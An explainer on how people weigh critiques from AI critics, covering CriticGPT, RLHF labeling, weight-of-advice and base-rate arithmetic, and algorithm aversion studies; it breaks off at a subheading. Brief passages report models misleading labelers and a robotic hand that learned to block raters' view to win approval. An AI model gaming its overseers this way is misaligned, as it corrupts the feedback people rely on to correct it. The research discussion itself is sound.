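# How People Weigh Critiques That Come From an AI

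## What an AI critique is and who receives it

A critique is a statement that a piece of work or a judgment has a particular fault. It may include a reason, a score or a suggested fix. An AI critic is a model prompted or trained to write critiques of answers, code, reviews or other work. People who receive these critiques have to decide how much to believe them, and psychologists, education researchers and AI developers have run experiments on how they decide.

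An AI developer pays a labeler, a person who rates or corrects model outputs, to check a short Python function that a model wrote. The function should open a file only if the file is inside a folder called "/safedir". The labeler finds nothing wrong and marks the code correct. Then an AI critic comments that line 12 has a security flaw. Line 12 only checks that the file's path begins with "/safedir", so the function would also open files in a neighbouring folder called "/safedir-old". The labeler can stand by the mark, change it, or spend ten minutes finding out whether the critic is right. The labeler and the line number are invented, but the flaw comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which prints a similar critique by CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to help labelers find errors in model outputs.

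### Critique, verdict, advice and explanation

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, define critiques as "natural language critical comments" and distinguish them from verdicts on an answer, judgements of a critique, and revised answers. In one of their examples, a story describes a quiet, hard-working king whose last words reveal that he is Steve from the video game Minecraft. The question asks for the story's setting, and the answer describes a medieval kingdom. A verdict on that answer would be a yes or no on whether it has a flaw. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. Someone can then judge whether the critique is valid and helpful, or write a new answer that takes it into account.

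In most experiments, advice means a proposed answer, such as a rewritten function or a number to replace one's own estimate. An explanation gives reasons, and it can accompany a favourable or an unfavourable verdict. Real systems often deliver several of these at once. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a fact-checking assistant whose output included search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, a rating and a confidence level, and they showed different raters different parts of it. The distinctions matter for reading the research because so much of it concerns forecasts and verdicts. A person who receives a comment on line 12 can check that line, but one who receives only the word "incorrect" has to check the whole piece of work.

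Critique and advice overlap. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, a 2026 paper on captioning videos, requires a critique to be accurate, complete and constructive, meaning that it also explains how to fix the fault. That makes sense when a model rewrites the caption from the critique, but a comment can identify a real fault with a poor remedy or none. CriticGPT's comment on the path test identified two weaknesses, similarly named folders and symbolic links (files that point to a location elsewhere), and suggested a different Python function for the comparison. That function compares whole folder names but does not follow links, so on its own it fixes only the first weakness, and a labeler could reasonably accept the critique but reject the suggested fix.

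A verdict can also be right when the critique behind it is false. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on overseeing AI has mostly asked whether judges reach the right decision about a solution, and much less often whether they found what was wrong with it. Suppose a critic reports a bug on line 12, but line 12 is fine and the real bug is on line 30. A labeler who believes the critic will correctly change the mark to "incorrect" because of a false critique.

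A critique can also be judged in parts. CriticGPT quotes passages from the answer and attaches a comment to each. McAleese and colleagues imagine one critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and another that raises two minor quibbles and gets nothing wrong. It is hard to say which is better, and a single score would hide how they differ. The researchers therefore had contractors rate separate features, such as whether a critique covered the severe problems and whether it invented any.

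### Whose work is at fault

Some AI critiques concern the reader's own work or judgment. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, set up for its 2025 meeting. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a chain of five language models went over it alongside the paper and posted comments to the reviewer. The comments addressed criticisms that were too vague to act on, questions that the paper might already answer, and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see them. Reviewers knew that a language model had written the comments, and they could revise their reviews or ignore the comments.

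At other times the critique is about something that another person or a model produced, and the reader has to judge that work. An example is a labeler who sees the comment on line 12 before giving any rating.

There are good reasons to expect people to respond differently when an AI critiques their own work than when it critiques work they are evaluating. A reviewer who is told that her criticism is vague has to admit a lapse to accept the comment, but she also knows what she meant, which the model can only infer. A labeler has no pride invested in a chatbot's code, and may know less about file paths than the critic does. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe two relevant tendencies in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias inclines people toward information that supports what they already believe. Automation bias inclines them to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to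 pay too little attention to signs that it is not. When an AI critic challenges someone's judgment, confirmation bias favors keeping the judgment, while automation bias favors accepting the critique.

The opening case involves both situations. The critic's comment disputes the model's code and also the labeler's own judgment that the code was correct. Had the comment arrived ten minutes earlier, before the labeler made that judgment, it would have disputed only the code. The same comment can therefore be a different kind of critique depending on when a person receives it.

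Ownership can be unclear in other ways. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that automatically checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI and comments on those where it finds a problem. Engineers write some of these changes themselves. Codex, the company's coding agent, writes others from start to finish, and the engineer who submits one is responsible for code they did not write. In peer review, AI could soon critique both the paper and the human review of it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) proposes AI critiques of the submitted paper for human supervisors to read, and AI checks that infer the score a reviewer's written comment implies and flag mismatches with the actual score.

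### The label on the critic and the label on the work

A source label is what the reader is told about who wrote the critique, whether or not it is true. The work being critiqued can also have a source label, and it is easy to mistake an experiment on one label for an experiment on the other.

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 505 people rated the logic of comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a false dilemma or a slippery slope. Participants were told that the comments came from a human, an AI, or a human and an AI working together, or were told nothing about authorship. Because the participants were the critics, this kind of experiment can show how people treat reasoning they believe is an AI's, but not how they treat an AI's critique of someone else's reasoning.

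In the code case, the function and the comment can each be labeled as written by a person or a model, which makes four combinations. A labeler who distrusts everything AI should be quicker to believe that line 12 is faulty if she knows a model wrote the function, but slower to believe it if she knows a model wrote the comment. If an experimenter switches both labels from "human" to "AI" at once, the two effects may cancel, and she will appear indifferent to the labels.

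### How labelers' ratings train models

Developers have a practical interest in how people weigh AI critiques, because labelers' ratings shape the models that the public uses. The main method for training models on these ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to hire 40 contractors as labelers. They wrote examples of good answers, which the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a labeler would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 wrote new outputs, the reward model scored them, and the training procedure adjusted GPT-3 to produce outputs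 that score well.

In the traditional form, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the reward model gives each output a score *r*, and the chance that a labeler prefers output A to output B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if A's score is much higher, A is almost certain to be chosen. Training fits the scores to the labelers' choices, and no later stage checks the functions against how file paths actually work. If labelers keep preferring functions with the faulty path test to safer ones, the faulty functions get higher scores and the final step teaches the model to write more of them.

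Human ratings are no longer the only training signal. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes training that also uses AI-generated feedback and, for mathematics and code, rewards that a program can verify. Most model providers still depend heavily on RLHF, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026).

### Why labelers miss errors, and what a critic is for

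In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) collect the reasons labelers make mistakes. Labelers get tired, lose interest or run short of time, and developers often pay them per example, which encourages them to rush. Sometimes labelers can't see what they need to judge. In one case the paper cites, people rated flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the viewers and the object instead of reaching for it, because the two look alike on a screen. Other tasks are too hard for labelers even with full information and plenty of time. A model can also mislead labelers, because training rewards whatever they approve of, and they may approve of a wrong answer given in a confident tone.

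These problems get worse as models advance. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that people must evaluate longer and more complex outputs with each new generation, and that training passes the errors they make under time pressure on to the system. Extra time and skill help only to a point. The contractors who wrote critiques of code for McAleese and colleagues reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of around fifty minutes on each example, yet some tasks required knowledge of particular software libraries that they did not have.

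Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge the work of models that have more knowledge than they do. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also mean checking a very large number of outputs. These methods include giving labelers an AI critic and debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge.

The argument for critics is that, as Saunders and colleagues say, it is easier to verify a bug than to find one. To find the flaw in line 12 unaided, the labeler would have to think of a folder that nobody has mentioned. Once a critique points out the flaw, she can verify it by creating "/safedir-old", putting a file in it and running the function. Recent work on improving human feedback includes tools that help evaluators detect errors, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

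The asymmetry weakens when the reported fault is obscure. McAleese and colleagues expect that contractors may struggle to confirm free-form critiques of such faults. They also warn that critics invent bugs, which could lead people into mistakes they would not have made alone. False critiques also take time to check. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want the AI reviewer to post a comment only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. They accept that the reviewer will miss some real bugs as a result, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. A critic is therefore useful only if its readers can tell true comments from false ones often enough to justify the effort of checking them.

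### The source-label experiment

To test whether people treat a critique differently because an AI wrote it, some researchers keep the feedback the same and change only who is said to have written it. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) explain that real AI and human critiques may also differ in content and quality, so comparing them would not show whether authorship affected people's responses.

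In the basic experiment, all participants read the same text, say the comment on line 12. Researchers randomly tell each participant that either an AI or an experienced engineer wrote it, and keep everything else the same. Participants then rate the comment for accuracy, usefulness or trustworthiness. In better designs, they also act on it, such as by changing a mark or revising a draft. Because the assignment of labels is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the label.

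Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, show how researchers refine the design. They took 50 pieces of relationship advice by people and 50 by the model GPT-4, and in their first experiment presented texts of both kinds under a human label, an AI label or no label. Varying the true and stated authors independently separates the effect of the words from the effect of readers' beliefs about who wrote them. The unlabelled group helps to show whether an AI label lowers ratings or a human label raises them. At the end of the experiment, they asked participants to recall their instructions and removed the 288 people out of 931 who could not. This left 268 people in the AI-label group and only 155 in the unlabelled one. When researchers drop people based on something that happened after random assignment, the remaining groups may differ in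 more than the label.

Asking readers to guess the author would be worse. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), which concerns feedback to trainee teachers, describes a circular problem in which readers infer the source of feedback from its quality, and so attribute good feedback to an expert.

Conversation is harder to control than a fixed text. Vu and colleagues gave 27 programming students two tutoring sessions by text chat, one with a tutor they introduced as human and one with a supposed AI. The same person typed the replies in both sessions and followed the same protocol, but the wording could not be identical because the tutor had to respond to what each student wrote.

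Researchers also need to measure uptake, or what people do with a critique, separately from what they say about it. A student can call feedback accurate and helpful and then leave the essay unchanged. Thakkar and colleagues measured uptake by comparing each review before and after the AI comments arrived, ignoring edits about as small as a corrected typo. They also tracked reviews that received no comments, because some reviewers revise anyway. The trial assigned comments at random, so it measures their effect, but it cannot isolate the effect of the AI label because every reviewer who received comments knew they came from a language model.

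Even a perfect label experiment can show that people give a critique less weight when they think an AI wrote it, but not which weighting is closer to right, because that depends on whether the fault the critique describes is real. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and record a description of each. A researcher then knows of at least one real fault in the code and can check whether a critique names it.

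## How much weight a critique deserves

To decide whether someone gave an AI critique too little or too much weight, a researcher needs to know both the weight the person gave it and the weight it deserved. When the judgment is a number, psychologists measure the first with a simple procedure. A person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is

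(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a rater gives an essay 8 out of 10, an AI critic gives it 5, and the rater settles on 7. The weight he gave the critique is (7 − 8) / (5 − 8), or 0.33, because he moved one of the three points between the scores. A weight of 0 means he ignored the critic, and a weight of 1 means he adopted its score. The weight is undefined when the two initial scores are equal, and it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, if the rater is annoyed by the 5 and raises his score to 9, the weight is −0.33. In the experiments on advice from people and algorithms reported in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) counted values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1.

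People usually move less than halfway toward the advice they receive, a pattern psychologists call egocentric discounting. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) put the common range of average weights at 0.2 to 0.3. A written comment like the one on line 12 contains no number, so this measure applies only if the reader gives a score or probability before and after reading it.

### The best weight for a score

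Whether 0.33 is too little depends on how far off the rater and the critic usually are. Suppose the essay has a true score, such as the average that a large panel of experts would give it, and neither the rater nor the critic is systematically harsh or lenient. The rater's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and the critic's have a standard deviation of 1. For now, suppose also that their errors are independent. If the final score gives the critic a weight of *w*, the variance of its error (the standard deviation squared) is

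w² × critic's variance + (1 − w)² × rater's variance,

which is smallest when

w = rater's variance / (rater's variance + critic's variance).

The best weight for the critic's score here is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, so the rater should have gone from 8 to 5.6. Over many essays, a weight of 0.8 would leave errors with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 for a weight of 0.33 and 2 for ignoring the critic. Averaging the two scores equally would leave 1.1, slightly worse than copying the critic's scores. The rater is much less accurate than the critic, but his score still deserves a fifth of the weight because his errors sometimes cancel the critic's.

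They cancel less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Rater and critic read the same essay, and a confident but wrong paragraph may impress both. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, and σ_R and σ_C are the rater's and critic's standard deviations, the best weight on the critic becomes

(σ_R² − ρσ_Rσ_C) / (σ_R² + σ_C² − 2ρσ_Rσ_C).

With a correlation of 0.5, this is (4 − 1) / (4 + 1 − 2), or 1. The rater should now adopt the 5, since his own score adds nothing. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, a paper on combining forecasts, mention a case that makes this intuitive, in which one forecast is the other plus extra noise. If the rater's error is the critic's error plus unrelated noise with a variance of 3, it has the example's standard deviation of 2 and correlation of 0.5 with the critic's error.

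At higher correlations, the best weight rises above 1. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 1.33, and the best final score is 4, below both the rater's and the critic's, because both have probably overrated the essay, the less reliable one by more. Acting on this in practice would be rash because small errors in estimating the variances and the correlation can change the weight a great deal in this region, as Radchenko and colleagues show. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, applies the same formula to measurements in particle physics and also warns that the correlation must be estimated accurately there.

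A rater rarely knows any of these numbers, but the formula still shows that shared errors are a reason to lean toward whichever judge is more reliable, which isn't always the rater. If rater and critic are equally reliable, the critic's best weight is 0.5 at any correlation short of 1. If the rater's errors had a standard deviation of 1 and the critic's had a standard deviation of 2, a correlation of 0.5 would cut the critic's best weight from 0.2 to 0. People may overlook the overlap altogether. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists did so with AI predictions based on the same X-rays they were reading.

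### What a flag is worth

Labelers often have to judge whether an answer contains an error at all, and a critic helps by flagging the answers it finds fault with. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged answer really is flawed:

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f),

where *b* is the share of all answers that are flawed, *d* is the share of flawed answers that the critic flags, and *f* is the share of sound answers that it flags. Suppose 20% of answers are flawed, and the critic flags 80% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 answers:

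| | Flawed | Sound | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 5% |

If the critic instead flagged 30% of sound answers, it would raise 24 false flags alongside the 16 true ones, and a flagged answer would have only a 40% chance of being flawed. Both critics catch 80% of flawed answers, so a labeler who knows only that figure can't tell which critic she has.

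The share of flawed answers matters just as much. If only 1% were flawed, a flag from the better critic would be correct about 7% of the time. People tend to overlook this. Psychologists call this *base rate neglect*, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines it, among other biases, in people who receive AI advice.

Even when an AI critic catches most errors, most of its flags can be wrong if errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that check bibliographies for fabricated or garbled references. In one of the test sets, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 91% of the bad references and 15% of the good ones, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 48% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. If half of all references were bad, about 85% of Opus's flags would be right. But if only 20 of 1,000 references were bad, Opus would raise about 169 flags to catch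 18 of them, so only 11% of its flags would be right. Gemini would raise about 59 flags and catch 10, so 16% would be right. Which model is better depends on how much harm a missed bad reference does and how long each flag takes to check. Kim and colleagues conclude that the rate of false flags is what limits the use of these tools, since a person still has to review every flag.

If a labeler has read the answer herself, her own estimate of the chance of a flaw is a better starting point than the 20%. The better critic is eight times as likely to flag a flawed answer as a sound one, so its flag multiplies the odds of a flaw by eight. Suppose she puts the chance of a flaw in some code at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. After the flag, the odds are 8 to 19, which is a 30% chance. This assumes that the critic's mistakes are unrelated to hers. If both tend to mistake unusual but correct code for flawed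 code, she should raise her estimate by less.

Whether to act on a critique also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If shipping a security hole is ten times as bad as rewriting a sound function, rewriting makes sense whenever the chance of a hole is above about 9%, so even the worse critic's flags would justify a rewrite.

The rate of false flags is hard to measure. Researchers often plant a known error and count any flag on an answer without that error as false, but the answer may have other faults. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports a human review of 25 flags that AI judges raised on answers without the planted error. Twenty-two pointed to a different real error, two were due to mistakes in the labels, and one was unclear. Anyone who counted all 25 as false alarms would give these judges too little weight. Studies also define "false-positive rate" differently. *Auditing AI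 peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of a reviewer's flags that are false, which is not the *f* in the formula.

### Two standards for discounting

A person can discount an AI critique by giving it less weight than the same critique would get from a human, or by giving it less weight than its accuracy warrants. An experiment that varies only the stated source can test for the first kind of discounting, but testing for the second requires a benchmark for how much weight the critique should get.

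People can favor an algorithm's advice over a person's and still give it too little weight. In an experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues asked for a visual estimate and then gave advice. Some participants saw the estimate of one person picked at random from 314 earlier participants, and others saw the estimate of an algorithm that averaged all 314. On average, participants gave the algorithm more weight (0.34) than the person (0.24). But a random peer deserves a weight of 0.5, and Logg and colleagues set the best weight for the algorithm at 1.0. Participants therefore underweighted both, and the shortfall was larger for the algorithm.

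If errors are independent, averaging 314 estimates divides the variance by 314, so the best weight on the crowd's average is 314/315, which is nearly the same as the figure of 1.0. The best weight stays the same even if everyone in the crowd has the same bias, as long as the participant shares it, because following the crowd then adds no further bias.

A rater can give an AI critic less weight than a human critic and still give it too much. Suppose each critic deserves a weight of 0.5, but he gives the AI 0.7 and the human 0.9. Persuading him to trust the AI as much as he trusts the human would make his scores worse.

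People aren't necessarily wrong to give the same critique different weight depending on its stated source. If a labeler can't check a comment, its source may be the best evidence she has about whether it is right, and she may have good reason to think one source is more accurate. Logg and colleagues raise a related problem with studies that compare an algorithm with a human expert such as a doctor. Nobody has established how much weight a single expert deserves, so it is unclear what to conclude when people prefer the doctor.

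### What an average weight hides

An average weight of 0.33 could come from a group in which everyone moved a third of the way toward the advice, or from one in which a third of people adopted it and the rest ignored it. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model declining, adopting and compromising as separate responses. Averaging is a more serious problem with critiques, because it doesn't separate the weight people give to true critiques from the weight they give to false ones.

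Selective acceptance means accepting true critiques more often than false ones. It is close to what researchers call appropriate reliance, which the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Of the 24 flagged answers in the table, 16 are flawed. Suppose three labelers had each marked all 24 as correct before seeing the flags. Ana checks each flag, accepts the 16 true ones and rejects the other eight. Ben also accepts 16, but picks them at random. Carla accepts all 24. Ana ends up with 24 accurate marks, Carla with 16 and Ben with about 13. Ben has the same average weight as Ana, 0.67, but does worse than he would have by accepting every flag.

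Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these failures by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information. Carla has a reliance loss, since nobody who accepts every flag could have done better. Ben has a discrimination loss because he follows the critic as often as he should but on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues also object to defining appropriate reliance as following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. That definition mixes up people's beliefs about the AI's overall accuracy with how well they judge each case. If Carla had no way to check the flags, accepting them all would have been her best choice, even though eight were false.

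*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. The extra detail made people more likely to follow correct advice (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%), but also more likely to follow wrong advice (64.6%, up from 56.2%). The gap between the two rates barely changed. Average accuracy can hide this, because following a usually correct AI more often can raise accuracy even when people are little better at telling its good advice from its bad.

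People in the second group made more correct decisions, 66.9% compared with 61.8%, mainly because they more often followed an adviser that was usually right. They would have scored 75% by following it every time. If the advice had been right only 40% of the time, as with flags from the worse critic, the same changes in behavior would have lowered their accuracy by about a percentage point. These were verdicts on prices, and a written critique may give people more to check, but the same arithmetic applies. A study that reports only how often people accept critiques can't show whether they are getting better at judging them.

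### When the reader can check the reason

The 67% and 40% figures apply when the labeler knows only which critic raised a flag. The comment on line 12 also gives a reason, which she can test by running the function. Suppose a test like this confirms 95% of true critiques and 5% of false ones. If it confirms the comment, the chance of a flaw rises to 97% for the better critic and 93% for the worse one. If it doesn't, the chances fall to about 10% and 3%. The gap between the critics shrinks from 27 percentage points before the test to between four and six afterwards, so a labeler who still judged by the source alone would be ignoring most of her evidence.

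Some critiques take more checking than others. Kim and colleagues sort bad references by how much work a person must do to confirm them. A single lookup can show that a reference's identifier doesn't exist, but a title that differs from a real paper's by one or two words takes much closer inspection. It makes sense to rely more on the critic's record in the second case, particularly when time is short.

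How much weight a critique deserves depends on the critic's record with that kind of fault. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in recent astrophysics papers and asked AI systems to review them. With detailed instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found about 80% of the numerical errors but only 18% of the misrepresented citations. Across the systems tested, comments about mathematics were the main source of false positives. If GPT-5.5 flags no numerical errors in a paper, its author has some reason to trust the numbers, but the lack of a flag on a citation is very weak evidence that the citation is sound. If 20% of citations were wrong and the model flagged 10% of the sound ones, 19% of the citations it didn't flag would still be wrong.

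## Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

How much people should rely on a critic depends on its record, but seeing that record can make people less likely to choose the better judge. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people became less willing to use a forecasting model after watching it work, even though it was more accurate than they were. The paper made "algorithm aversion" a standard term, which now usually means relying less on an algorithm than on a person, even when the algorithm is as good or better. Four years later, Logg and colleagues reported an apparently opposite effect, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

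### Abandoning a better forecaster

In the first of Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's five experiments, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had later ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten applicants. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

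People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. This also happened in the three other experiments that varied what people saw. In two of these, people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and for 83% of them the model did better during practice. Even those who saw the model do better chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline experiment this difference could have been due to chance.

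Pride in one's own work does not fully explain this. In the last experiment, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and they were also less likely to choose the model's after seeing it perform.

People still expected the model to do better than they would after seeing it perform. In the larger airline experiment, with 1,036 people, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. People who had seen both perform expected 16 and 9. The true figures were 6 and 2, so experience made both expectations more accurate, but it made people's choices worse. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

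Confidence ratings help explain the choices. In all four experiments that tested this, seeing the model perform lowered people's confidence in it. Seeing the human's performance reliably lowered confidence in the human in only one. People who were equally confident in both mostly chose the human. The model had to seem better to be chosen, and a few visible mistakes were enough to remove that advantage.

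### More weight for the same advice

Logg and colleagues changed only the source label and measured the weight of advice. The labels "algorithm" and "people" were both true, because the advice was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and averaging is a simple algorithm. In three experiments, the average weight of advice was higher under the algorithm label:

| Task | Participants | Advice from people | Advice from an algorithm |
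|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict songs' places in the next pop chart | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how much one person would like another as a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The dating result surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgment and decision making, to predict it. On average, the researchers expected people to give advice from a person 0.14 more weight than advice from an algorithm.

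Algorithm appreciation weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. In another experiment, 403 people were given the airline task without seeing any record of past performance. Of those choosing between the model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves.

The preference for algorithmic advice also disappeared among experts. Logg and colleagues had 70 US national security professionals and 301 online participants do the photograph task and make three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to people, but the professionals gave little weight to either. Rebholz (2023), who modeled expertise and source together, likewise found that experts take less advice and treat human and algorithmic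 advice alike. Professionals may therefore resist an AI critic for reasons that have little to do with AI.

The professionals also forecast less accurately than the online participants when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. This is weak evidence that ignoring advice hurt them, because there were only three forecasts and the advice on one was bad. That advice gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyberattack, and sanctions were later imposed.

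### Why the two findings are compatible

None of the people in Logg and colleagues' experiments saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's experiments, people who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it to the human or had no clear preference. Both sets of experiments suggest that people start out with a fairly favorable view of algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also measured what happens after people see the model make mistakes.

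The two papers also measured different things. Suppose the rater who gave an essay 8 out of 10 would give an AI critic's score a weight of 0.4 and a colleague's a weight of 0.3. An experimenter who measures the weight of advice will record algorithm appreciation. But if the rater had to submit either his own score or the AI's, unchanged, he would probably submit his own, because he gives it more weight than the AI's. An experimenter who saw only this choice might record algorithm aversion, even though the rater's opinion of the AI was the same in both cases.

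### When people discount everyone's advice

The rater's preference for his own score is an example of egocentric discounting, which affects advice from any source. Logg and colleagues attribute it to egocentrism and overconfidence. In their airline experiment, people were more confident in their own forecasts than in another participant's, even though the two would be equally accurate on average.

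People respond modestly to signs of an adviser's quality. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets with 17,296 people. They moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Whether 48% is too little depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are, but the right weight for the essay critic with independent errors was 80%.

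This general reluctance can easily be mistaken for aversion to AI. If an experiment offers people only AI advice and they give it a weight of 0.35, they seem to distrust the AI, but they might have given a person's advice a weight of 0.30. The airline choices allow a rough separation of the two. In those choices, 34% of people preferred their own forecast to the algorithm's, but only 12% preferred another participant's forecast to the algorithm's. By that comparison, about two-thirds of the apparent resistance to the algorithm was attachment to one's own judgment.

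People's self-confidence can also affect how often they use an algorithm without changing their opinion of it. In one of the admissions experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues made the bonus easier to earn for some people by accepting any forecast within 20 percentiles. These people became more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often, but they were about as confident in the model as everyone else.

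The distinction affects what a developer needs to fix. Suppose a labeler dismisses the AI's comment on line 12 and would also have dismissed it from a colleague. Persuading her that the AI is as good as a colleague would not help, because she rejects the comment out of confidence in her own mark.

### The average effect

Meta-analyses pool many such experiments by converting their results to a common scale, usually Cohen's *d*. Here, *d* is the mean response to an AI minus the mean response to a human, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. A negative *d* means that people responded less favorably to the AI.

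Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from 76,142 people, and their online results give an average *d* of −0.21. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found an average of −0.15 across 287 effects. Both differences are small. With a *d* of −0.15, a randomly chosen response to the AI would be more favorable than a randomly chosen response to the human about 46% of the time, when 50% would mean no preference. The two collections probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

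The effects also vary widely around the average. Zehnle and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78. If true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favor the AI, so even the direction of the next result can't be safely predicted from the average alone.

Aversion seems to be shrinking. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average was −0.42 for work published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for work from 2020 onward. In the later period, measures of what people thought of the AI showed no aversion (0.02), although feelings (−0.17) and behavior (−0.19) still favored humans. Li and colleagues also found that acceptance rose over time, even after adjusting for the kind of task and AI, which suggests that the trend isn't only due to researchers choosing tasks where people mind AI less.

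Zehnle and colleagues' studies had all appeared by the end of 2023, so few can have involved the language models behind today's AI critics. A newer experiment did use them. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), 349 people in Britain marked five answers to economics questions as correct or incorrect and earned 50 pence for each accurate mark. Everyone saw the same answers, but some people believed that economists had written them, others believed that AI chatbots had, and a third group received no information about the source. Half the participants judged answers to questions with clear mathematical solutions, and half judged answers to questions that called for more opinion. The label made no significant difference in either case.

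This result is compatible with a small effect. Each label had fewer than 70 readers for each kind of question, and it takes about 700 per group to detect a *d* of 0.15 reliably. For the mathematical questions, Antoniou also tested whether the labels were practically equivalent and found that they were, but the test allowed for a difference of nearly 15 percentage points in how often people marked answers as correct.

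Research now shows a slight average preference for humans over algorithms, between about a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation. There is too little evidence on language models to tell whether people also prefer humans to them.

### What makes people more or less averse

How people respond to an algorithm depends heavily on which human it is compared with. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average effect was −0.27 when the alternative was a human expert and 0.01 otherwise. About four in five of the effects came from comparisons with experts, whereas Logg and colleagues' human advisers were ordinary participants. Much of what the literature calls aversion to algorithms may therefore be respect for experts, which is sometimes justified. If so, a labeler might prefer a senior engineer's comment to an AI's, but an AI's comment to another labeler's.

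#### The task

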